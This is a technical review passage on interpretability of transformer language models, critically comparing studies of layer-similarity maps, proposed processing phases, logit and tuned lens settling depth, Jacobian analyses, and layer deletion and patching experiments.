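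Clustering is less objective than it looks, because the researcher usually chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm returns that number whether or not the layers form distinct groups. Spectral clustering, a common choice, treats the layers as points joined by links whose strengths are the similarities, and cuts the weaker links. The same null model can be divided into layers 1–3, 4–10 and 11–32. Any two layers in the same group then have a cosine of at least 0.57, while layers 1 and 32 have a cosine of only 0.18. But layers 10 and 11, which are in different groups, have a cosine of 0.95, so the border between them doesn't mark a sharp change.

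A better test compares pairs that are the same number of layers apart. If a border is real, pairs that straddle it should be less similar than pairs with the same spacing on either side, after allowing for the baseline from the vectors' lengths. The null model has no such dip.

Gong and colleagues handle this problem well. Their map has a large block of similar layers in the middle, and they describe the network as expanding, levelling off and then compressing. They divide these stages at layers 9 and 17 but call those layers only "descriptive anchors", and the pattern held when they moved the borders slightly. A version of the model with random weights had a different profile. They also measured the states' movement separately on 272 datasets, and it was generally smallest in the middle stage and largest in the last.

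### Two reports of three phases in language models

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, studied GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have 12, 22 and 28 layers. Their 150 prompts, each 5 to 15 tokens long, covered word categories, small changes of wording, analogies, reasoning and ambiguous words. They averaged the states over each prompt's tokens, then computed the cosine between neighbouring layers. They report values of 0.35 to 0.55 for GPT-2's early layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle phase and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last, and call these phases encoding, elaboration and output preparation.

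A formula places the borders at one-quarter and three-quarters of the depth, so their matching positions in the three models are not a finding. The angle between successive updates, which the study also measures, doesn't line up with these borders. It peaks in layers 2–5 of GPT-2 and layers 5–9 of Qwen2.5, and each range contains that model's first border, at layer 3 in GPT-2 and layer 7 in Qwen2.5.

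As a control, Pandey and colleagues ran the prompts through untrained models with the same architecture and random weights. The cosine stayed above 0.92 at every layer. Training must therefore contribute to the low early values, because neither the architecture nor the geometry of high-dimensional vectors is enough to produce them.

But training also changes the size of the updates. If an update is at right angles to the state, a cosine of 0.92 means the update is 0.43 times as long as the state, while cosines of 0.35 to 0.55 mean it is 1.5 to 2.7 times as long. The untrained models therefore don't show what pattern would appear if updates had their trained lengths but unrelated directions. Finding that pattern requires the baseline calculated from the ratio of the vectors' lengths.

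The control doesn't rule out an effect of the first token either. In the middle layers of many trained models, the first token's state is enormous. If it is 14 times as long as each of nine other states, which are unrelated to one another, it accounts for 96% of the squared length of their average. The cosine between neighbouring averages would then be low where the first token's state becomes enormous, high while it stays that way, and lower again where it shrinks, so this one token could produce a three-phase curve. An untrained model wouldn't show the curve, because the enormous state develops during training. Repeating the measurement without the first token would show whether that token is responsible.

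The researchers also ran a control in which they shuffled the order of the layers, but it adds little because shuffling destroys any trend with depth, including the one in the null model. The numbers are also worth replicating before anyone relies on them, because the caption of a figure about ambiguous words refers to "mock data", and its ratio of 6.5 is outside the range of 4.9 to 5.6 that the text gives for the three models. The cosine results are in another figure, so the problem may not affect them. Pandey and colleagues describe all their findings as observational.

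Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, found a similar pattern with CKA. They used up to 2,000 Wikipedia sequences and four models: GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions instead of predicting the next token. Their version of CKA replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls quickly with distance, so the score depends more on which states are close together. They describe three blocks on the map, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialisation.

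The paper presents the map as a way to identify the phases automatically, but gives no rule for placing the borders. The more detailed roles it assigns to GPT-2's layers, such as "syntax analysis", come from earlier literature. The measuring point is also unclear. The paper uses states taken "after layer normalization but before residual connections", which could mean the normalised copy of the stream that a block reads, or the block's output before the model adds it to the stream. Similarity across a group of layers would be more interesting in the second case, because separate outputs don't share a running sum.

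The paper's numbers for GPT-2 support one border better than two. Fu and colleagues fitted a linear map to each layer's effect on the states and counted the directions it used substantially, which they call its effective rank. The rank was 683, 740 and 728 for the first three layers, dropped to 323 at the fourth, and then rose at every layer, through 357, 384, 419, 468, 540, 628 and 711, to 756. The drop is abrupt, but the rise after it has no break between "compression" and "specialisation". When they repeated the analysis with a method that can capture nonlinear relationships, the rank stayed high throughout, so whether compression appears depends on the method.

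### Nearest neighbours in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein passed 2,048 web texts through 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they took each text's last-token state and found the 10 other texts with the most similar states. They measured the similarity of two layers as the average fraction of these neighbours that the layers share. If the neighbours were random, two layers would share about 0.5% of them.

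This measure uses only the lists of neighbours, so it can compare layers from models with different widths. Its maps have one model's layers along one axis and another model's along the other.

One example is an announcement for a series on ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had 7 of the text's 10 neighbours in common. Layer 30 of Llama had none in common with layer 10, but 6 in common with layer 40 of Gemma. So the text's neighbours changed with depth, and they changed in a similar way in two models trained by different companies.

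Across all the models, the maps had a bright band along the diagonal, which means that layers at similar relative depths tended to match. To test this, Wolfram and Schein compared the cells near the diagonal with the rest. The cells aren't independent, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so they built random maps from 5-by-5 patches of the real one, which kept the local resemblance but scrambled the diagonal. The difference in the real maps was significant for every pair of models (p ≤ 0.005).

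A match between layers of two separately trained models is stronger evidence than a block in one model's map. Layers of one model look alike partly because they share a running sum, which separately trained models don't. The two models' coordinates also differ, so a few large dimensions can't line up by accident. Something else must explain why layer 30 of one model arranges the texts as layer 40 of the other does, and why it matches that layer better than layer 20 does. The agreement also can't come from a researcher choosing block borders by eye.

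Many of the texts that the two earlier layers placed near the ice-climbing announcement ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so those layers may have been responding mainly to the ending. Wolfram and Schein point out that this wouldn't explain why both models respond to the ending at one depth and not at another. The similarity may also come from the training data, since both models learned from much the same internet. The result supports the idea that the models process text in a common order, but it doesn't show whether the stages involve grammar, meaning or the last few words.

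A diagonal band can also appear without distinct phases. If representations change steadily at every layer, and in a similar way in every model, the map will have a band but no borders. Actual maps do have some coarser structure. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers matched almost one for one. The larger model's many middle layers corresponded to only a few in the smaller one, and the late layers all looked fairly similar.

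The band also depends on the texts. It was present for film reviews but became faint when one model read English books and the other read German translations. In that case, the middle layers were more like each other than like the early or late ones.

### Comparing the links between tokens

*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) compares how layers organise the tokens inside a text. At each layer, it links every token after the first to the earlier token with the closest state, and these links form a tree. The distance between two layers is the number of links that appear in only one of the two trees. If "sat" links to "cat" at layer 10 and to "the" at layer 11, and nothing else changes, the distance is 2.

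Rotating all the states or multiplying them by the same number doesn't change the tree. A single token with a huge state can dominate CKA but not this comparison, because it is so far from the other tokens that few will link to it. The shared running sum still makes neighbouring layers' trees similar.

Maps of Llama 3.1 8B made with this measure showed distinct groups of layers along the diagonal, which Sakajo and colleagues call islands. Maps of the same model made with cosine similarity and CKA looked different. The islands were similar in the 8B and 70B Llama models, and somewhat different in the 7B and 72B Qwen2.5 models.

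They then clustered the layers separately for each of 100 multiple-choice questions and measured how well the groups agreed using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for chance agreement. With three groups and English questions, the link measure scored 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.93 for Qwen2.5 7B. Cosine similarity scored 1.0 and 0.99, and CKA 1.0 and 0.92. On Chinese questions, the link measure still scored 0.93 and 0.87, but CKA fell to 0.67 and 0.53.

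Agreement can be high even when the borders between groups are blurred. Sakajo and colleagues measured sharpness with conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's total similarity that goes to layers outside it. Lower conductance means a sharper border. A uniform map cut into k equal groups has a conductance of 1 − 1/k, which is 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75 for two, three and four groups. The cosine maps of Llama on English questions had conductances of 0.48, 0.63 and 0.73. The clustering found the same groups in nearly every question, but they were hardly more separate than arbitrary slices of a uniform map. The link measure gave somewhat sharper borders, with conductances of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.68.

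The paper also gives the individual groups for one question. A group's conductance in a uniform map depends only on its size, which gives us a baseline for each:

| Model | Layers in group | Conductance | Same group in a uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–3 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4–17 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18–32 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–7 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
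| Qwen2.5 7B | 8–20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–28 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Llama's first four states, including the embedding, are clearly separate from the rest. Its middle group has a higher conductance than the uniform map, so it is better described as the states left between the other two groups than as a group itself. In Qwen2.5, all three groups are moderately more distinct than in the uniform map.

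To see what the islands contain, Sakajo and colleagues looked for pieces of tree that recur from layer to layer. In Llama's layers 1–3, one piece linked repeated words, such as "approximately" to an earlier "approximately". From layer 4 to layer 16, another linked consecutive words of the instructions. With the logit lens, Llama's answer letters, A to D, began to appear at layer 18, where the last group starts. In Qwen2.5 they appeared at layer 22, one layer after its border. This is useful support for the grouping because the clustering doesn't use the logit lens. But it comes from a case study, and a match over many questions would be more convincing.

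They also removed about a tenth of the layers from instruction-tuned versions of both models, choosing those whose neighbours were most similar. For Llama, removing the layers selected by cosine similarity (24–27) lowered the average score on six tasks from 53.8 to 45.7, while removing those selected by the link measure (23–26) lowered it to 50.1. For Qwen2.5, the link measure did slightly worse than cosine similarity, 43.7 against 45.3. A clearer-looking map was therefore not reliably better for choosing which layers to remove.

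### How alignment between layers develops

Maps of training checkpoints show when a pattern appears. Sakajo and colleagues made them for OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers published many intermediate versions. After only 1,000 training steps, the map already had large islands in the higher layers. Later in training, these islands shrank and neighbouring layers became more alike. Because large islands can appear so early, they don't show that the layers have settled into specialised roles.

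*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (2026) tracked the weights instead of the states, in six models from four families. It measured whether neighbouring layers' MLPs have the same dominant directions. These directions aligned early in training, first near the output and then progressively back towards the input. Pythia and BLOOM later kept the alignment, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama gradually lost it.

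The study attributes the difference to the function inside the MLP. Pythia and BLOOM use GELU, a smooth curve that the MLP applies to each number separately. OLMo-2 and TinyLlama use SwiGLU, which multiplies two sets of numbers together so that one controls how much of the other gets through. The explanation is plausible, but the model families also differ in training data and other parts of their design. Training two otherwise identical models, one with each function, would be a cleaner test.

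In the OLMo-2 family, neighbouring layers' MLP weights became less aligned during training, while the layers' links between tokens became more similar. These results are compatible because a layer can write in directions largely unrelated to its neighbour's and still leave most tokens closest to the same earlier token. A bright band next to the diagonal of a state map is therefore only weak evidence that neighbouring layers perform similar operations.

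### What each layer does to a small change

The Jacobian provides different evidence because it describes how a layer responds to a change, not just the states before and after the layer. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated how a tiny change in the state entering each layer alters the state leaving it, using 1,000 text samples and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B).

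Llama's layers, numbered 0 to 31, can be divided into three regimes. In layers 0–4, the most amplified change grows about a million times as much as the least amplified. This ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5–19, then rises to between 100,000 and a million in layers 20–31.

A second measurement changes steadily across layers instead. It compares the input directions a layer responds to most with the directions of its responses. The score is 1 if they coincide and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Early layers therefore turn a change in their input into a new direction, while late layers mostly stretch or shrink it without changing its direction.

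Much of that rise comes from the identity matrix that the residual connection adds to every layer's Jacobian. After Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, the score stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The late layers' own computations still redirect changes, but their contribution is smaller relative to what the residual connection passes through unchanged.

OLMo 3's developers published the model's random starting weights, which allowed a comparison between the trained and untrained models. The untrained model already scored lower in its early layers (0.64) than in its middle (0.95) or late ones (0.98). After training, the scores were 0.43, 0.65 and 0.86. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the division into regimes is largely architectural, while training produces the steady gradient. Some of the contrast between early and late layers therefore exists before training,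 which is another reason to compare every map with one from the untrained model.

The study also grouped the dimensions of the residual stream by how their values rise and fall together across texts. These groupings became gradually less alike as the distance between layers grew, with "no discrete phase boundaries".

### How far the borders agree

The positions are easiest to compare as fractions of each model's depth:

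| Study | Model | Method | First border | Second border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakajo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | clustering, one question | 11% | 55% |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B | Jacobians | 16% | 63% |
| Sakajo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | clustering, one question | 27% | 73% |
| Pandey and colleagues | three small models | fixed formula | 25% | 75% |

The two studies of Llama 3.1 8B agree most closely. Their borders lie within three layers of each other, although one study compares links between tokens and the other compares derivatives. Two borders placed at random would both fall that close to the Jacobian study's about 5% of the time. This agreement is encouraging but not decisive, because the clusters come from a single question and both methods respond to the growth of the residual stream.

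The borders between groups vary considerably from model to model. The first group takes up about a tenth of Llama 3.1 8B and more than a quarter of Qwen2.5 7B, so a formula for the border that fits one model will be wrong for the other. The share a group covers also depends on model size. If early layers match one for one, as they nearly did between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, a group that ends at layer 15 covers 47% of the smaller model and 19% of the larger.

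There is fairly good evidence that the first few layers differ from those that follow, and reasonable evidence of another change in the second half. The position of this later change ranges from 55% to 75% of the depth, and in some measurements the change is gradual. The division into three groups has the weakest support. A well-known account, which a later section examines, divides the depth into four stages, and the cosine maps of Llama on English questions gave equally reproducible groups whether the researchers divided the layers into two, three or four.

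## Following one token's prediction through the layers

The maps in the previous section average over many tokens, and an average can show phases that no single token goes through. Following one token means reading the prediction at its position at each layer, computing its divergence from the final layer's prediction, and plotting that divergence against depth. The examples below use JS divergence in bits, which ranges from 0 to 1.

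### Four common shapes

A curve that falls close to zero in the early layers and stays there suggests an easy prediction, such as "York" after "New". The same curve can also appear when a default guess turns out to be right. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow Pythia-6.9B as it labelled texts "positive" or "negative". On average, "positive" was the preferred label until the last layer. If the model finally labels a text "positive", the curve could therefore look settled before the model has used the text at all. Curves for some "negative" texts with the same prompt would reveal the default.

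A steady decline in divergence suggests that each layer improves the prediction a little, but growing confidence alone can also produce it. Suppose the final prediction is 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "sun", and that the logits are a quarter of their final values a quarter of the way up, half at the midpoint and three-quarters at three-quarters of the way up. The divergence falls from 0.14 to 0.05 to 0.01 bits, although the ranking of the tokens never changes.

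If the curve falls, rises and falls again, the model may have switched from one answer to another. The same bump appears when a layer is overconfident in the right answer. Suppose the final prediction is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), where the first number is the probability of "cat". One layer gives (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), and the next gives (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). The divergence rises from 0.01 to 0.22 bits, even though "cat" is the top token in all three. A row of top tokens beneath the curve would show this.

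In the last shape, the curve stays high through most layers and drops in the final few. The drop may mean that the prediction forms late, but under the logit lens it may also come from the change of coordinates described earlier. A tuned-lens curve can help rule out the change of coordinates.

A late improvement in the correct word's rank can be a sign of a poor prediction. In the master's project *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) used the logit lens to track the rank of the word that came next in the text. When that rank improved sharply only in the last quarter of the layers, the model's final prediction was wrong 86.1% of the time, even with near-synonyms counted as correct. The final probability reveals a good part of this problem, although Rathi argues that it can't. It averaged 0.035 for these words and 0.166 for words that rose early. Tracking the rank also requires knowing the next word in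 the text, which a user doesn't have while the model is generating.

### Two rules for settling depth

To compare many tokens, we need to reduce each curve to one number, the layer at which the prediction settled. Let D(l) be the divergence of layer l from the final layer, and let t be a threshold. There are two common rules:

arrival: the smallest l with D(l) ≤ t

staying: the smallest l with D(m) ≤ t for every m ≥ l

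Suppose the first four layers of a five-layer model have JS values of 0.60, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the arrival rule gives layer 2, because 0.40 is the first value below the threshold. The staying rule gives layer 4, because layer 3 goes back up to 0.65. Only the staying rule registers the revision, and it does so only for some thresholds:

| Threshold | Arrival | Staying |
|---|---|---|
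| 0.70 | layer 1 | layer 1 |
| 0.50 | layer 2 | layer 4 |
| 0.30 | layer 4 | layer 4 |
| 0.05 | layer 5 | layer 5 |

A threshold of 0.5 bits is also very loose. In the four-layer example used earlier to compare the measures, layer 2 favoured "dog" and the final layer gave "cat" a probability of 0.90, yet their JS divergence was only 0.40 bits. The arrival rule would have counted layer 2 as settled even though it favoured a different word. Many studies avoid the threshold by checking only whether a layer's top token matches the final layer's, and either rule can use that test instead.

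Noisy readings can make the arrival rule pick too early a layer and the staying rule too late a one. If each of ten early layers has an independent 5% chance of coming within the threshold by luck, the arrival rule will pick too early a layer for 40% of tokens. If each of the 20 layers after the true settling point has an independent 5% chance of straying outside the threshold, the staying rule will pick too late a layer for 64%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so real errors should be less frequent, but noise can still make the two rules give different layers even when the model never revises its prediction.

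Both rules always return an answer, because the final layer's divergence from itself is zero. A settling depth equal to the number of layers therefore means only that no earlier layer qualified. This affects averages, as in Rathi's results for the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B. That project uses a compromise rule, under which a word settles when its rank stays the same for five consecutive layers, and it assigns layer 28 to any word that never settles. The average settling layer was 27.9 for proper nouns and 21.9 for conjunctions. If the recorded layer is the first of the five, no word can settle after layer 24, so the average for proper nouns implies that only a few per cent of them settled at all. In that case, the six-layer gap partly reflects how many words of each type settled, and reporting that share separately would be clearer.

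### Common words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues describe a general pattern they call "guess-then-refine". They gave four models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) passages from English Wikipedia cut off at random points, and used published tuned lenses to find the top token at every layer. They sorted those tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

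In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. By the final layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of the first-layer guesses that were among these ten tokens, and nearly all of those outside the thousand most common. Across the models, roughly 60 to 80% of early guesses changed by the final layer.

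Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of context. In the early layers, the model has had few chances to collect information from other positions, so its best guess is a word that is common in text generally.

### Do the guesses belong to the model or the lens?

In the same early layers, most of the logit lens's top tokens are instead rare ones, from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's poor decoding of early layers. That is reasonable, since rare tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary and random errors would usually produce one. But the common words appear only after the tuned lens has applied its learned correction, so the correction might be supplying them.

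They tested this in two ways. First, they compared the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token with the average in the model's final predictions. The averages matched closely even in early layers, so they concluded that the lens doesn't put extra probability on common tokens.

That test can't rule out the worrying case. A tuned lens that can extract nothing from a layer learns to output roughly the model's average prediction everywhere. Its average probabilities would be right, but its top token would be the same common word at every position. We should therefore expect a large excess of common words among the top tokens of any well-trained lens that can extract little from its layer.

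The second test used a lens retrained for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This is better evidence because it shows that the number of training examples for "the" isn't the cause. However, the other common tokens kept their full weight. If their unembedding vectors resemble the one for "the", training on them would also raise the score of "the".

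Gupta and colleagues also argue that a biased lens would favour common words at every layer, because every layer's lens has the same training objective. But a lens trained on that objective would default to common words only where the hidden state contains little other information, which is mainly in the early layers. A cleaner control would be to train a lens on hidden states shuffled between texts, so that it could learn only the averages. If that lens predicted common words as often as the real lens does at layer 1, their dominance there would not be evidence of anything specific to the model.

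The first layer probably contains some information about the text. When its guess was one of the ten most common tokens, it matched the final prediction around 20% of the time. Those ten tokens together make up about a third of the final predictions, or about 3% each on average, so guessing one of them regardless of the text would match only about 3% of the time. The results support the claim that early layers contain little that identifies the next token, at least in a form that a linear map can extract. They don't show that the model itself first predicts "the" and that later layers then change that prediction.

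In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. They took the hidden state at the answer position while the model was labelling a text "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D after an insertion in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one in a later layer. In three of the four models, this change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked the valid options above all other tokens. The depths didn't match in Llama 3 8B because the lens ranked "neutral", which wasn't an option, among the top tokens for the labelling task. So the lens can indicate roughly when a model settles on a type of answer, though the experiment doesn't test the claim about common words.

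### Which tokens settle early

If early guesses are mostly common words, common words will seem to settle early. Using the arrival rule for first place, Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" arrived at around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives arrived closer to layer 20. Both models have 32 layers. They take this to mean that easier words need less computation. But a lens that outputs "the" by default will match the final prediction at layer 1 whenever that prediction is "the". The order was the same under the staying rule, which removes matches that later layers undo but not a default that remains correct throughout.

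Gupta and colleagues' results for factual answers are harder to explain by word frequency. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", for example, "City" is easy to predict. Single-token answers became top-ranked at about layer 15. The researchers suggest that the first token of a longer answer takes more layers because the model also has to anticipate the rest. This explanation is less certain because the difference between single-token and longer answers disappeared for wrong answers.

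Evidence that models in general use less depth for easier problems is weaker. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* varied the difficulty of questions about family relationships by changing how many relationships the model had to combine. Only some of the larger models needed fewer layers to reach plausible answers to the easier questions.

Hu measured settling during free generation in six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, using the logit lens and the staying rule for the top token. The nine prompts covered metallic glasses, machine learning and films at three levels of complexity, and the models always chose their most probable token. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. Llama's share is only slightly above the 25% expected if settling layers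 were spread evenly over the depth. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled at 87% of the depth.

The settling layer also varied with the topic. Hu expressed this as the share of a model's parameters in the layers above the average settling layer. That share was between 7 and 24% in the five models other than gpt-oss-20B. It differed between topics by a factor of up to 1.8.

Repetition complicates these comparisons. On one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens in a run of 2,048. A model copying its own recent text can predict the next token easily, so some of Llama's earlier settling may come from the loops. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself heavily in some runs and still settled latest. Repetition also affects the comparison between topics, since two of Qwen3-8B's runs on films turned into repeated lists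 of titles. Measuring all the models on one fixed text would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text it wrote.

Hu's finding of late settling is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' figure of layer 5 for determiners, because Hu's lens and rule both favour later results. The final answer usually appears later with the logit lens than with the tuned lens, and the staying rule can never give an earlier layer than the arrival rule.

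Hu also found that the entropy of the predictions fell in the middle layers, before the top token settled. The predictions had by then narrowed to a few candidates, but the top one could still change. A divergence curve can therefore fall substantially while the eventual answer still ranks second or third.

### A correct answer lost near the end

A layer's prediction can get closer to the model's final prediction without getting closer to the correct answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied counting how often a letter occurs in a word, a task that language models do badly. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were divided equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B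 answered "1" almost every time, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers nearly evenly.

The models nevertheless had much of the information they needed. Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at each layer to recover the correct count, and tested it on words it hadn't seen. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers of all the models. They then used the logit lens at the end of the prompt to measure a gap:

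gap = probability of the answer given − probability of the correct answer

The gap grew in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the correct count, which a few late components then suppress.

This argument has two weak points. First, the classifier's high accuracy comes from the end of the word, but the model makes its prediction at the end of the prompt, where accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. Some of the information may never have reached that position. Second, a classifier can extract a count that the model itself doesn't use.

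The other is that the gap can grow without any suppression. Suppose a middle layer gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.001 each, the final layer gives them 0.50 and 0.30, and the correct answer is "2". The gap rises from 0 to 0.20, although the probability of the correct answer has increased 300-fold. Datta and colleagues averaged the gap only over wrong answers, about 100 of them. The gap at the final layer is always positive for a wrong answer, so if the middle layers give both digits little probability, it has to grow after those layers. Leaving out correct answers matters most for Qwen2.5-3B, because a model that nearly always answers "1" is right on about a third of the questions. On those questions, the same late shift towards "1" would have looked like the later layers promoting the correct answer.

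An intervention supports the claim of suppression more directly. When Datta and colleagues copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt, one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently made the first prompt's correct answer less likely. They acknowledge that such methods may not give a complete causal account. It would also help to compare how often the correct digit leads in a middle layer and then loses, and how often a wrong digit leads and then loses to the correct one.

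The study gives good evidence that late layers push towards a habitual answer, whether or not the correct one was ahead before. On a plot of divergence from the final layer, that push appears as a late drop, even when the habitual answer is wrong.

### When the top token and the distribution disagree

The layer at which a prediction seems settled also depends on what we compare. *From Words to Amino Acids* shows this for protein models, whose vocabulary is essentially the 20 standard amino acids. The study applied tuned lenses to 26 models from seven families, using 40 proteins that the lenses hadn't seen in training. For each layer, it measured both KL divergence from the final prediction and how often the top amino acid matched the final one.

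In many of the models, the top amino acid in the early layers already matched the final prediction fairly often, and the match rate stayed stable through much of the network. The KL divergence in these models dropped clearly only towards the end, so the layer at which a prediction counts as settled depends on which measure is used.

An early layer can have the same top token as the final layer even when its probabilities are very different. Suppose the final layer gives the amino acid leucine a probability of 0.60 and divides the rest equally among the other 19. If an early layer gives leucine 0.10 and also divides the rest equally, leucine is still its top token, but its KL divergence from the final prediction is 0.75 nats. The divergence falls below 0.1 only in a later layer, such as one that gives leucine 0.45. Comparing top tokens is enough if we only want to know which amino acid the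 model will predict, but the KL divergence matters more if we intend to sample from the prediction or use its probabilities.

A stable match rate is not enough to support the study's conclusion that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer. If 60% of positions match at layer 10 and 60% at layer 20, as few as 20% might match at both. Applying the staying rule to each position separately would show how many predictions were fixed. Chance also produces some early matches, at a rate of at least 5% with 20 equally likely amino acids and higher if the model often predicts the same common one.

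The pattern doesn't hold in every model family either. In the larger versions of ESM2, a widely used protein model, the match rate starts lower and rises most in the final layers, so both measures suggest that the prediction forms late.

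## Testing what a divergence pattern means

A curve or map can show that the states or predictions at two layers differ, but not whether the model uses the difference. In the toy model from the first section, a layer turned the state by 62 degrees without changing the prediction. To find out whether a real model uses a difference, a researcher has to change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output.

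Suppose a divergence curve for a 32-layer model drops sharply at layer 20, and the proposed reading is that the model settles on its answer there. These tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Test | Procedure | Result that would overturn the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Second readout | Redraw the curve with a tuned lens | The new curve is already low at layer 10 and has no drop at layer 20 |
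| Untrained or shuffled control | Use a model with random weights, or compare each layer's prediction with the final prediction for a different text | The curve drops by as much at layer 20 |
| Skipping or swapping | Leave out layers 19–21, or change their order | The output hardly changes |
| Patching | Copy the state after layer 21 at the last position into a run on a prompt with a different answer | The second run keeps its own answer |

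If the drop remains when the texts are mismatched, layer 20 may only be promoting words that are likely in any text. If the second run still gives its own answer after patching, its later layers are getting that answer from other positions, so the copied state did not determine the output.

### Additive but not independent

Subtracting a layer's update from the final state fails to estimate that layer's effect, even though the final state is a sum of updates. Hewitt explains why in the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Every later layer computes its update from a state that includes the earlier layer's update, so changing one update also changes the later ones, in ways that depend on the MLPs' nonlinear functions, the normalisation and what attention draws from other positions.

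For example, let the state be a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 2, which makes it 3. Layer 2 adds any amount by which the state exceeds 2, so it adds 1 and the final value is 4. Subtracting layer 1's update from the final value gives 2. But if we skip layer 1, layer 2 receives 1 and adds nothing, so the final value is 1.

Skipping a layer can also understate its contribution. Suppose layer 2 instead raises the state to 3 whenever it is lower. With layer 1 in place, the state is already 3, so layer 2 adds nothing. Without layer 1, layer 2 adds 2, and the final value is still 3. Skipping layer 1 therefore has no effect on the final value, although layer 1 supplies two-thirds of it in the normal run. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, and it makes a skip that changes nothing weaker evidence than one that changes a lot.

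Hewitt also points out that the additive form is weak support for the logit lens. Even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the rest. The lens would be valid by design only if the last layer depended linearly on the middle ones, which it doesn't. Residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that behave almost additively, but only experiments can show how close to additive a given model is.

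### Removing and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining, and swapping did less harm than deleting. Changes at the two ends of the network did most of the damage. Without its first layer, every model spread its predictions widely over the vocabulary, and Lad and colleagues infer that this layer works as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as deleting the first in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions after that swap.

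They combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages of processing:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine word pieces and neighbouring tokens into units | Severe damage from deletion; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | A linear classifier best separates the senses of words such as "bank" in the middle layers, while logit-lens entropy is still high |
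| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidate tokens | Entropy and divergence fall; neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The interventions support a distinction between the ends of the network and the middle, but not between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, because the models tolerate deletions in both stages. The evidence for a boundary between those two stages is the falling logit-lens curve and the rise in token-promoting neurons, which peak at about 85% of the depth. These are not independent, because the logit lens uses the unembedding and Lad and colleagues identified the neurons by multiplying their output weights by it. If the middle layers use different coordinates, the lens will be inaccurate there and token-promoting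 neurons will be hard to recognise.

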